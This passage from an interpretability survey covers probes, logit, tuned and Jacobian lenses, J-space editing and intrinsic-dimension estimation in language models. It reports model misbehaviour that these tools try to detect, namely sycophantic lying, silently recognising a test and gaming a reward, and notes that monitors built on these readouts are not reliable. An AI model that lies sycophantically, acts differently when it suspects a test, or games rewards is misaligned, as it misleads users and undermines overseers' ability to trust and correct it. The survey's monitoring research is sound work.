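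Other properties vary differently across layers. Punglia and colleagues could read the language of a problem almost perfectly at every depth they tested, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the identity of the current token is easiest to read in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle, and cautions against assuming that representations shift smoothly from words to meaning with depth. In Gemma 4 12B, which takes in audio without a separate encoder, *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) finds acoustic properties such as pitch early and the identity of speech sounds in the middle layers. A linear probe explains 46 percent of the variance in pitch at layer 24 but only 24 percent by layer 48.

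Middle layers do well on many tasks and often give the best general-purpose embeddings, but a good layer in one model may be a poor one in another. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) probed for three kinds of failure in medical answers. The probes worked best at layers 17, 15 and 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, and at layers 24, 9 and 5 in Qwen2.5-7B. Their three-way accuracies were only 51.5 and 46.9 percent, against about 34 percent for random controls, so the exact layers are less certain.

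### Transfer to new data

High accuracy on held-out statements of the same kind is weak evidence of accuracy on other kinds. The probes that Poulis and colleagues trained on affirmative statements scored an AUROC near 0 on negated ones ("The city of Paris is not in Australia") at layers 4 to 10, labeling the true ones false and the false ones true. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same data handled negation well. Two directions explain the difference. Negation reverses the positions of true and false statements along one direction but not along the other. At layer 7, the direction that reverses explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variance and the stable one about 10 percent. The two were equal at layer 12, and the stable one dominated in later layers.

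In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested transfer on a larger scale at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the other four. They also tested probes on sycophantic lying, which is closer to intent. A model answered a science question, then received it again from a user who claimed expertise and stated a preferred answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, the reply counted as sycophantic lying. Probes trained on such replies recognised new examples with an AUROC above 0.95, so the property is readable, but probes trained on ordinary truth scored only about 0.55 on the same task.

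The problem seems to come partly from post-training, which turns a text predictor into a chat model. Probes trained on ordinary truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist, but that probes trained on narrow data miss them. That's plausible, though this probe was trained on every kind of lie it was tested on and might still fail on a new kind.

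In late 2026, *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* still cited weak transfer between datasets and sensitivity to paraphrases and typos as problems. It listed joint training on diverse data among the more promising remedies.

### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A powerful enough probe could read almost anything about the prompt from any layer. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that the last-token state almost surely determines the whole prompt, so anything that can be computed from the prompt can in principle be computed from that state. A large probe might do this computation itself, and its accuracy would then reflect the probe's abilities more than the model's.

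In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could predict the tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. For part-of-speech tagging on ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5, so its extra 0.1 points on the real task may well come from memorising. With ten hidden units, the MLP scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and its selectivity rose to 16.6.

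Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower tagging accuracy than the first (96.6 against 97.2 percent) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). This is perhaps because a classifier can more easily recognise the word from the first layer and look up its usual tag.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replied that one should measure how much effort a given accuracy takes. Suppose that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. If a shared probe gives the correct label a probability of q, sending that label costs −log₂ q bits, which is 1 bit for q = 0.5 and 0.15 bits for q = 0.9. They start by sending a thousandth of the labels without any probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on these,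 use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | probe trained on all earlier blocks)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, the probe picks it up from a few examples and the rest are cheap to send.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
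|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

At layer 0, the large MLP probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but encoding the random tags took many more bits. Code lengths also stayed stable across ten probe settings, so seeing the difference doesn't require tuning the probe.

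Neither method protects against a pattern that is simple and wrong. For example, a truth probe trained on affirmative statements could rely on the direction that reverses under negation, and it would still learn quickly and get a short code. Control tasks also depend on words that recur between training and test data, whereas a statement normally occurs only once. The nearest equivalent for truth probes is to shuffle the labels, which no probe can then predict on new statements. Transfer tests are more informative. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how complex a probe should be, and that some prefer whichever probe performs best.

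### Readable information may go unused

A model may carry information that its later layers ignore. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing a property from BERT's activations and measuring the damage to its word predictions. They trained a linear classifier for the property, projected all activations onto the space perpendicular to its weights, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this until the classifier did barely better than always guessing the most common label. As a control they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 percent of the words correctly. (It could see each word it had to predict, which is why the figure is so high.)

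| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
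| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case. A probe finds them easily in the final layer, but removing them made word prediction marginally better. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation (0.085) with how much removing a property hurt word prediction, although six data points are hardly enough to establish one. The result was different when the target words were masked, as in BERT's own training. Removing phrase boundaries then lowered word prediction accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, and removing them from the middle layers did more harm than removing them from other layers.

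The layer where a property is easiest to read may also differ from the layer where the model depends on it most. When words were masked, coarse part of speech was easiest to read near the top of the 12-layer BERT, but removing it did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12. When words were visible, the damage peaked at layer 11, with a loss of 41 points, whereas Tenney and colleagues had placed parts of speech early in the network.

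However, removing 738 of 768 directions leaves very little information of any kind, and even the random control fell to 12.3 percent. The control may also be too mild, because k random directions out of d contain on average k/d of the total variance, while the directions a classifier finds could contain far more. Punglia and colleagues had a similar problem when they removed ten directions fitted to language differences. The original probe's accuracy fell to between 24 and 36 percent in three of their four models. Removing ten high-variance directions fitted without language labels also did a lot of damage, while removing ten random ones did none. A probe retrained on the edited activations still identified the language more than 99.7 percent of the time, which suggests that making one probe fail is much easier than removing the information it uses.

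Newer removal methods change the activations less. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the amnesic experiments with two of these methods and found that both isolate the effect of a property better than the original procedure. Experiments that add a direction instead of removing it also suggest that the direction most useful for reading a property may not be the one the model uses. When Ying and colleagues steered along directions specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Steering along the general truth direction made performance slightly worse, even though that direction is more useful for reading.

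### What a probe says about edited states

Probes learn from natural activations, and this leaves part of their weights undetermined. Let v be a direction of length 1 along which natural activations do not vary, so that v·h equals the same number c for all of them. Take any trained probe, add a multiple a of v to its weights, and subtract ac from its bias. For every natural activation,

(w + av)·h + (b − ac) = w·h + b + a(v·h − c) = w·h + b

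For any value of a, the new probe makes the same predictions as the old one on both training and test data. If we edit the state by moving it a distance β along v, the new probe's score changes by β(w·v + a). Because a is arbitrary, this change can take any value, so the training data are equally compatible with a probe that classifies the edited state as true and one that classifies it as false.

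An idealised example illustrates the negation failure. Each statement has two coordinates: g is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and p equals g for affirmative statements and −g for negated ones. Affirmative statements therefore occupy only (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where g − p is zero. A probe that reads g and a probe that reads p agree on every affirmative statement and disagree on every negated one. Here ordinary text produces the unfamiliar states, but a steering vector can also produce them.

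In practice, if the training activations don't vary along a direction v, a penalty on large weights sets w·v to zero, because weight along v increases the penalty without improving the fit. The probe then gives the same answer however far an edit moves the state along v, but this is a result of the penalty and isn't evidence about the model. Real activations vary at least slightly in most directions, so they do constrain the weights, but only weakly where the variation is small. If the standard deviation along v is 0.01, adding 5v to the weights shifts the scores of natural activations by about 0.05, but shifts the score of a state moved by 2 along v by 10.

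This freedom is large in real models. The activations Ying and colleagues studied have 8,192 coordinates but effectively vary in fewer than 100 dimensions. The ordinary cosine between two probes' weights accounted for 56 percent of the variance in how well one probe transferred to the other's data. Weighting directions by how much the test activations vary along them raised the figure to 98 percent. A truth probe is therefore a poor check on whether steering has made a state "more truthful", unless the edit stays within directions along which the probe's training data varied.

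## What do intermediate states say when translated into words?

A lens turns an intermediate state into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens roughly describe the state. Because a lens needs no labels, its output can include concepts that nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe detects only the property that its training labels define. However, it is hard to tell how much of the description comes from the state and how much from the lens.

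### Three lenses and their assumptions

The three main lenses all end with the model's own last steps, normalisation and multiplication by the unembedding matrix W. They differ in what they first do to h, the residual stream after layer ℓ.

| Lens | Scores | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | softmax(W norm(h)) | Intermediate states already use the final layer's coordinates |
| Tuned lens | softmax(W norm(Aₗh + bₗ)) | The content of a state is whatever best predicts the model's output |
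| Jacobian lens | softmax(W norm(Jₗh)) | One average linear map can stand in for all later layers |

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. The final stream is h plus everything that later layers add, and the logit lens leaves those additions out. This does little harm near the top of the model, where few additions remain, but more in earlier layers. Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023. For each layer, it learns a matrix Aₗ and an offset bₗ, which are trained to reproduce the model's final probabilities.

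Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its matrix is the average

Jₗ = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)]

over positions t, over the same and later positions t′, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. A derivative from a single prompt mixes a state's general tendency to make the model say a word with the use of that state in one context, and averaging is meant to isolate the general tendency. Counting later positions lets the lens pick up concepts that the model may mention only several tokens later. In their tests, ten prompts were already enough to beat the other two lenses.

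A two-coordinate example, which ignores normalisation, shows how the lenses can disagree. In it, "spider" has the unembedding row (0, 1), layer ℓ represents it as (1, 0), and the later layers turn (1, 0) into (0, 1). The logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0, because the two vectors are perpendicular. The Jacobian lens first maps (1, 0) to (0, 1), so it gives a score of 1. The tuned lens may miss "spider" for another reason. If texts that produce this state mostly continue with "eight", training pushes the lens towards "eight" because that is the best prediction.

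The Jacobian lens has its own weakness because it applies a derivative to the whole state, not just to a small change in it. This would be exact only if the later layers acted as a single linear map that was the same in every context. They don't, so only experiments can show whether the approximation is good enough.

### One prompt through the layers

Gurnee and colleagues, who mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, number layers by percentage depth, from 0 to 100. To answer one of their prompts correctly with "red", the model must first infer that the text is about Mars. From the early middle layers upward, the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it returns fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens returns "red" from layer 38 onward without first showing "Mars".

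The sequence is even clearer in arithmetic. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 are absent from the readout in roughly the first third of the layers, then rise in rank together. They separate around layer 71 and reach first place in the order the calculation requires, with 21 first, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

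A readout could still reflect a computation without playing any part in it, so the team tested whether editing the states changed the model's answers. Each token has its own lens vector, the corresponding row of WJₗ, and the team swapped a state's coordinates along two such vectors. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping the "spider" and "ant" coordinates changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-step prompts like this, the swap produced the matching new answer in 70 percent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

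Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model computes the animal first and then uses it to compute the answer. If the vector for "spider" worked only because it contained a little of "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The team also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens recovered these steps most reliably in every set, though its lead over the logit lens was modest in two of them. The tuned lens came last, and in the early layers it barely uses the state. Its matrix is close to the identity there, and its advantage over the logit lens in predicting the output comes from the offset bₗ, which is the same for every input. The tuned lens best matched the model's next-token probabilities, and the Jacobian lens matched them worst. The ranking therefore depends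 on the purpose, and the test on intermediate steps suits the Jacobian lens because it was designed to find unspoken steps.

### Three bands of layers

In Sonnet 4.5, the readouts of the Jacobian lens fall into three bands. Up to about layer 38, they are mostly noise. Between about layers 38 and 92, they contain abstract concepts that may appear in neither the prompt nor the output. In the last few layers, they become predictions of the next token. For example, the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top token was "orange" over a range of layers, then "edly", the rest of the word, in the final layers.

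Several measurements place the boundaries at similar depths. Around layer 38, the readouts become sharply peaked on a few tokens, and the top token starts to persist from one position to the next. Near the final layers, this persistence fades and agreement with the next token jumps. The geometry of the lens vectors also changes across layers, and comparing it between pairs of layers reveals an early, a middle and a late block.

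All of these measurements depend on the lens, so the noise in the first third could mean either that the early layers contain no verbalisable concepts or that the lens can't decode them. To avoid this problem, the team ran an experiment in which they replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, (1 − α)e_B + αe_A, and measured where the resulting state lay on the line between the states produced by each country alone. In early layers, its position followed α. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one end until α crossed a threshold, then flipped to the other, much like the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found between pairs of prompts.

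This is good evidence that something in the model itself changes around that depth, though gradually, since the transition narrowed over roughly layers 21 to 42. It doesn't show that earlier layers contain no information. The truth probes of Poulis and colleagues already worked on simple statements well within the first third of Llama-3.1-8B, although a probe can find information in a form that no lens translates into words.

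Improved versions of the lens suggest that some of the noise comes from the method. The R-lens, which is designed for the early layers, changes how derivatives pass backward through the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which groups similar states at each layer, computes one Jacobian per group, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard the groups with poor readouts. In their tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier version, but they present the result as preliminary.

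It is less clear how far the three bands generalise. Gurnee and colleagues write that the transitions are more gradual in some models, that sampling only 25 layers makes them look sharper than they are, and that they chose the upper boundary partly after the fact. *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* reports a stronger objection from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who ran Anthropic's released code on open-weight models and found no clear three-band structure. But in the commentaries that Anthropic invited from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model. The two results are compatible, because intermediate concepts can appear in the readouts without forming neat bands. The bands also don't have to match the stages that appear when researchers delete layers.

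### A small share of the variance with a large effect

The lens vectors outnumber the stream's coordinates, so a weighted sum of them can produce almost any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of states that a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce with positive weights. In the middle band, about 25 vectors are active at a typical position. Together they explain at most 10 percent more of the variance than the same number of random directions, so most of what the stream carries lies outside the J-space.

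The small J-space part strongly affects the model's answers. The team built a vector for each of many concepts by averaging states from prompts such as "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracting the average for other concepts. Only 6 to 7 percent of a typical vector's variance lay in the J-space. They then prompted the model to choose and name an item from a category, and used these vectors to swap its choice for another. Swapping only the J-space part put the replacement among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the rest of the vector rescaled to the same size.

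This is partly true by construction, since lens vectors are defined as the directions that on average make the model say particular words. Two-step reasoning is a fairer test because the intermediate concept never appears in the answer. For these prompts, the team built vectors for the intermediate concepts without the lens and, as before, split each into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space parts changed the answer accordingly in 61 percent of trials, and swapping the remainders did so in 28 percent. The 28 percent fell to 6 percent when the team held the J-space coordinates at their original values, so most of the remainder's effect also passes through the J-space.

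In a broader experiment, the team suppressed the J-space by removing the ten most active lens vectors at every position over a range of layers, except those for tokens the intact model was about to output. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on summarisation, translation and sonnet writing dropped well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5, while performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

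The comparison with random directions is a weak control here, as it was for amnesic probing. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplifies lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, so removing them disturbs the model more, whatever they represent. The tasks the model could still do are better evidence, because general damage would probably have impaired them too.

A much smaller edit, swapping one language for another, shows the same division. The team gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens coordinates. The model then answered French when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

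The team also tried to suppress concepts by telling the model to copy a sentence without thinking about, for example, the Golden Gate Bridge. A concept appeared in the readout about as often when the prompt forbade it as when the prompt merely mentioned it, but considerably less often when the prompt called it irrelevant to the task. In a test with 40 concepts, words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93 percent of the trials that forbade a concept, and "damn" in 82 percent. In the base model, before post-training, the figures were 17 and 30 percent. The team tentatively interprets these words as a sign that the model monitors its own processing, but concedes that the instruction itself may trigger them, rather than the failure to suppress the concept.

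### What the readouts miss

The lens has one vector per token, so it can't show a concept that takes several tokens as a whole word. "Blackmail", for example, appears only as "black". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a template lens, which has a vector for each of about 12,700 common words, made by averaging the states just before that word would come next. It handles long words about as well as short ones, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips ahead to the answer. A list of words also doesn't show how concepts relate to each other. For example, "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many different thoughts. Some readouts make no sense to readers, and the team hasn't established why.

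A concept's absence from the readout is even harder to interpret. When the model continues a text with fixed-width lines, it breaks each line at about the right place, so it must keep track of the line's length. But no numbers appear in the readout, and exchanging counts in the forties for counts in the sixties doesn't move the line break. When the model is asked how many characters a line has, numbers appear at twenty positions in one example, and the same exchange changes its answer from 46 to 65. The model can thus use information that the lens doesn't show, which limits what anyone can conclude from a readout that shows nothing worrying.

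The outside debate has been mostly about consciousness. Global workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the finding a landmark because it gives the theory a mechanistic, testable form, though they also examine where the parallel fails. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, Hoel argues that the J-space is an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) acknowledges that the experiments do not settle whether Claude is conscious. Hoel's argument leaves open whether the lens reads intermediate states correctly, and the results of the exchanges don't depend on any theory of consciousness.

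### Directions that natural states do not take

A more direct challenge to the lens comes from geometry. A Jacobian describes the effect of a push in any direction, including directions in which no natural state lies. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, split the Jacobian J at each state into

J = JP_T + JP_N

where P_T projects a push onto the tangent space of the activation manifold and P_N projects it onto the normal space. The averages of the two parts add up to the matrix that the Jacobian lens uses.

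The model's behaviour on natural states determines the tangent part but not the normal part. Suppose natural states are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and f(x) is some output. Compare it with

g(x) = f(x) + (‖x‖² − 1)(b·x)

for any vector b. The added term is zero everywhere on the circle, so f and g agree on every natural state. But the gradient of this term on the circle is 2(b·x)x, which averages to b. The average gradients of f and g therefore differ by b, and b can be any vector at all.

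Mackey and colleagues prove a general version for smooth functions. Outputs on the manifold determine the averaged Jacobian only along directions that are tangent to the manifold at almost every state, and a curved manifold may have no such directions. The probes in the previous section were also underdetermined, but only along directions in which natural activations never vary. The averaged Jacobian is less constrained because a direction can be tangent at one state and normal at another. The lens's readouts could therefore change while the model's outputs stay the same, so the lens is not guaranteed to be reliable for monitoring.

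As a remedy, Mackey and colleagues tried averaging only the tangent parts in Qwen-2.5 7B, OLMo-2 7B and LLaMA-3.2 3B. They expected this to work, but the tangent-only lenses did substantially worse than the full one, and much of the signal turned out to come from the normal part. This is partly because tangent parts can cancel when averaged. For example, if an output increases with the angle around a circle, its gradient points up at (1, 0) and down at (−1, 0), so the two gradients cancel even though each is informative. In the three models, the tangent parts cancelled more in deeper layers.

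How much this matters for the lens depends partly on how accurately the tangent space can be estimated. Mackey and colleagues take the nearest neighbours of each token in the embedding table, find the main directions among them, and follow these directions through the layers with Jacobians. In a small network whose geometry they knew, this recovered the correct directions almost perfectly. In a language model, nobody knows the correct directions. The initial estimate is also uncertain, since Robinson and colleagues found that the estimated dimension of the embedding table varies widely from token to token. Any tangent direction that the method misses is counted as normal, so the normal part may include some directions in which natural states do move.

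Even if the split is accurate, the normal part isn't arbitrary in practice. Training and limited capacity constrain how a network behaves away from natural states, and Mackey and colleagues stress that the normal part was highly informative in their experiments. The successful exchanges in Claude also suggest that the lens vectors correspond to something the model uses. This evidence covers only the models tested, and a model with different training would need its own tests.

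Filtering the state worked better than filtering the Jacobian. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a state is a sum of concept directions, and making any active concept stronger or weaker keeps the state on the manifold. The state would therefore lie in its own tangent space. By contrast, a point on a circle around the origin is perpendicular to its tangent. Projecting a state onto its tangent space should therefore keep the linear concepts and remove many of the curved ones. In Qwen, applying the ordinary lens to the projected state improved the readouts on five of six sets of prompts and made no difference on the sixth. In the other two models, it improved the readouts on three sets but made them worse on arithmetic, for which some earlier work had found curved representations.

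### Models that describe activations in sentences

A list of tokens can't express "the user has taken a dangerous dose", so researchers also use language models to describe activations in free text. The simplest method inserts an activation into a prompt that asks the same model to explain it. LatentQA and activation oracles use a model trained on activations paired with questions and answers. A natural-language autoencoder consists of two models trained together, one to turn an activation into text and the other to rebuild the activation from that text.

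Such descriptions are much richer than a token list, but they can also contain things that the activation doesn't. A large decoder may infer a plausible description instead of reading it from the activation, just as a large probe may solve a task itself. An autoencoder has a built-in test for this, because a poor description should make the activation hard to rebuild. But as Gurnee and colleagues point out, the model that rebuilds the activation can learn to use invented details, so a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the text is true.

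Their own oracle lens is meant to reduce this risk by describing an activation with a short list of phrases, which a separate, frozen model turns into directions. The activation must be approximately a sum of these directions with positive weights. In a conversation where a user mentions an overdose of a painkiller, Haiku 4.5's activations yielded the phrase "this dosage be toxic and that's dangerous!" before the model had begun its reply. The tighter constraint lowers accuracy, and the phrases account for 31 percent of the variance after the activations are rescaled to vary equally in all directions.

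Planting a known concept gives a more direct check. Viswanath described a small test of this kind in a forum comment responding to Nanda, who did not trust natural-language autoencoders enough to treat their descriptions as ground truth. The autoencoder's descriptions included the planted concepts, with no false positives in four control conditions. They also included concepts planted outside the J-space, which were missing from the model's own reports. But a planted concept may be much easier to read than a natural one.

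Agreement between methods can help where no ground truth exists. At 198 of about 94,000 positions in test conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, an autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the model had silently recognised a test. Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to compute a score based on just the words "fictional" and "simulation", which separated these positions from a sample of the others with an AUROC of 0.853. The score also fell on all eleven sets of test prompts when the team rewrote them to look like real use, although the drop was statistically significant for only eight. These results make it more plausible that both methods detect something real, but they fall far short of reliable detection because the flagged positions are so rare. A detector that wrongly flagged 5 percent of the other positions would produce more than 20 false alarms for each of the 198.

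The team also gave an AI investigator different tools and asked it to judge 18 claims about what had happened inside Opus 4.6. In four of six cases, the investigator did about as well with the Jacobian lens as with the autoencoder. It did much worse with the lens in a case where the model answered an English message in Russian (6.0 against 9.9 out of 10) and in one about gaming a reward (4.5 against 10.0). The correct answers came from the earlier study of the autoencoder, so the comparison favors the autoencoder.

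Demand for these tools is growing because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it riskier to rely on written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Anthropic's interpretability team has found translating internal states into text more tractable than fully explaining a model's mechanisms, and the company already runs monitors based on such translation in production. But as of December 2026, the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

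## How many dimensions do the representations occupy at each layer?

Splitting a push into tangent and normal parts, as Mackey and colleagues did, requires knowing the number of tangent directions, which is the intrinsic dimension of the activations. Researchers estimate it from samples and generally get values in the tens or lower, even for vectors with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Across layers, the estimates usually rise to a peak and then fall. Several papers interpret the peak as a stage at which the model extracts a text's meaning. But Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that this rise and fall doesn't reflect intrinsic dimension at all.

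### Estimating dimension from neighbours

The most common estimators use only the distances between neighbouring activations. TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs the distances r₁ and r₂ from each activation to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. It assumes that activations lie at random, with even density, on a d-dimensional surface that is flat at least as far as the second neighbour. The volume of a ball of radius r then grows as rᵈ. Given r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂, so the probability that it lies within r₂/m of the centre is the ratio of two volumes, (1/m)ᵈ. For the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, this means

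P(μ > m) = m⁻ᵈ, for m ≥ 1

The density has dropped out, so it may differ from one region to another. Taking logarithms turns this into an exponential distribution with mean 1/d, since P(ln μ > t) = e⁻ᵈᵗ. The maximum-likelihood estimate of d from N activations is therefore one divided by the average logarithm:

d̂ = N / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_N)

Suppose five activations have the ratios 1.02, 1.05, 1.10, 1.04 and 1.08. Their logarithms are about 0.020, 0.049, 0.095, 0.039 and 0.077, which sum to 0.280, so d̂ = 5/0.280 ≈ 18. Five activations are far too few in practice, because the relative error is roughly 1/√N, which is 45 percent here and 1 percent for 10,000 independent activations. The estimate also depends on small differences between ratios. Half of all ratios are below 2^(1/18) ≈ 1.04 in 18 dimensions and below 1.02 in 36 dimensions.

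An older maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE), by Levina and Bickel, uses k neighbours instead of two. If Tᵢ is the distance from x to its i-th neighbour, then

d̂(x) = [ (1/(k−1)) Σ ln(T_k / Tᵢ) ]⁻¹, summed over i = 1 to k−1

This gives one estimate per activation. With k = 2, averaging the reciprocals of these estimates and inverting the result gives the TwoNN estimate. A larger k makes each estimate less noisy but requires the surface to be flat and evenly filled over a larger area.

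GRIDE, the generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, compares the k-th neighbour with the 2k-th. The larger ball contains twice as many neighbours, so its radius is typically about 2^(1/d) times that of the smaller one, whatever the value of k. The ratio μ of the two distances has the density

f(μ) = d (μᵈ − 1)^(k−1) / (B(k, k) μ^(d(2k−1)+1))

where B is the beta function, and GRIDE chooses the d that makes the observed ratios most probable. With k = 1, the density becomes d/μᵈ⁺¹, which is the one behind TwoNN.

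The choice of k sets the scale of the measurement. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, is three-dimensional at distances smaller than its thickness, two-dimensional at somewhat larger ones, and nearly three-dimensional again once the neighbours include points on other folds. With activations, noise inflates the estimate at small scales, while curvature and uneven density distort it at large ones. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) therefore tried successive powers of two and chose, by eye, a k that could be halved or doubled with little effect on the estimate, often 32. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) used TwoNN on a random quarter of their data, which also increases the scale because the neighbours are further apart.

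No choice of scale removes the estimators' bias in high dimensions. When Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points from balls of known dimension, TwoNN and MLE both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew sharply as the true dimension increased. For this reason, many papers treat the estimates as lower bounds.

All three estimators measure local dimension. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from global dimension, the number of linear directions that the whole cloud fills. A wire winding through a space with 100 coordinates has a local dimension of 1 but can have a global dimension of 100.

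### Rise, peak and fall

Valeriani and colleagues measured the dimension of the representations at each layer in ESM-2, a family of protein models, and in iGPT, which generates images one pixel at a time. They averaged each layer's normalised copy of the residual stream over all positions of a protein or image, so each point they analysed is an average that the model itself does not compute.

On about 25,000 proteins, the estimated dimension of ESM-2's representations peaked within the first third of the network, at about 20, 25 and 32 for the three model sizes, from smallest to largest. It then dropped to between 5 and 7 in all three, stayed there for more than half of the layers, and rose again at the end towards its value at the input. ESM-2 learns by filling in hidden parts of a protein, so its last layers have to recover details of the input. On 90,000 images, the estimates for the three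 sizes of iGPT peaked at about 25, 28 and 32. They fell to a minimum of about 22 some 40 percent of the way through the network, and in the two larger models they rose to a second, shallower peak.

Classes were easiest to recognise where the dimension was low. On the protein plateau, about 80 percent of a protein's ten nearest neighbours were its distant evolutionary relatives, compared with about 40 percent in the last hidden layer. In the largest iGPT, the share of neighbours with the same image label was highest near the minimum dimension, at 35 percent. A first test on Llama 2 70B gave a messier profile with three peaks in dimension, but states with the same sentiment label again clustered best at the first minimum after a peak.

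Cheng and colleagues studied five language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates: OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. They recorded the last-token state on 20-token pieces of books, encyclopedia articles and mixed web text, using 10,000 pieces for each estimate. In four models, the main peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five also had a second peak near the end, which was as high as the first only in OLMo. The paper connects the main peak with five other findings:

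| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The peak depends on learned structure | Untrained models have no peak, and it grows during Pythia's training. On shuffled text, the estimates stay low in all layers |
| Neighbours change | Prompts that are nearest neighbours at the peak are often far apart in the first layer |
| Models agree with each other | Nearest neighbours in one model's peak layers tend to be close together in another's |
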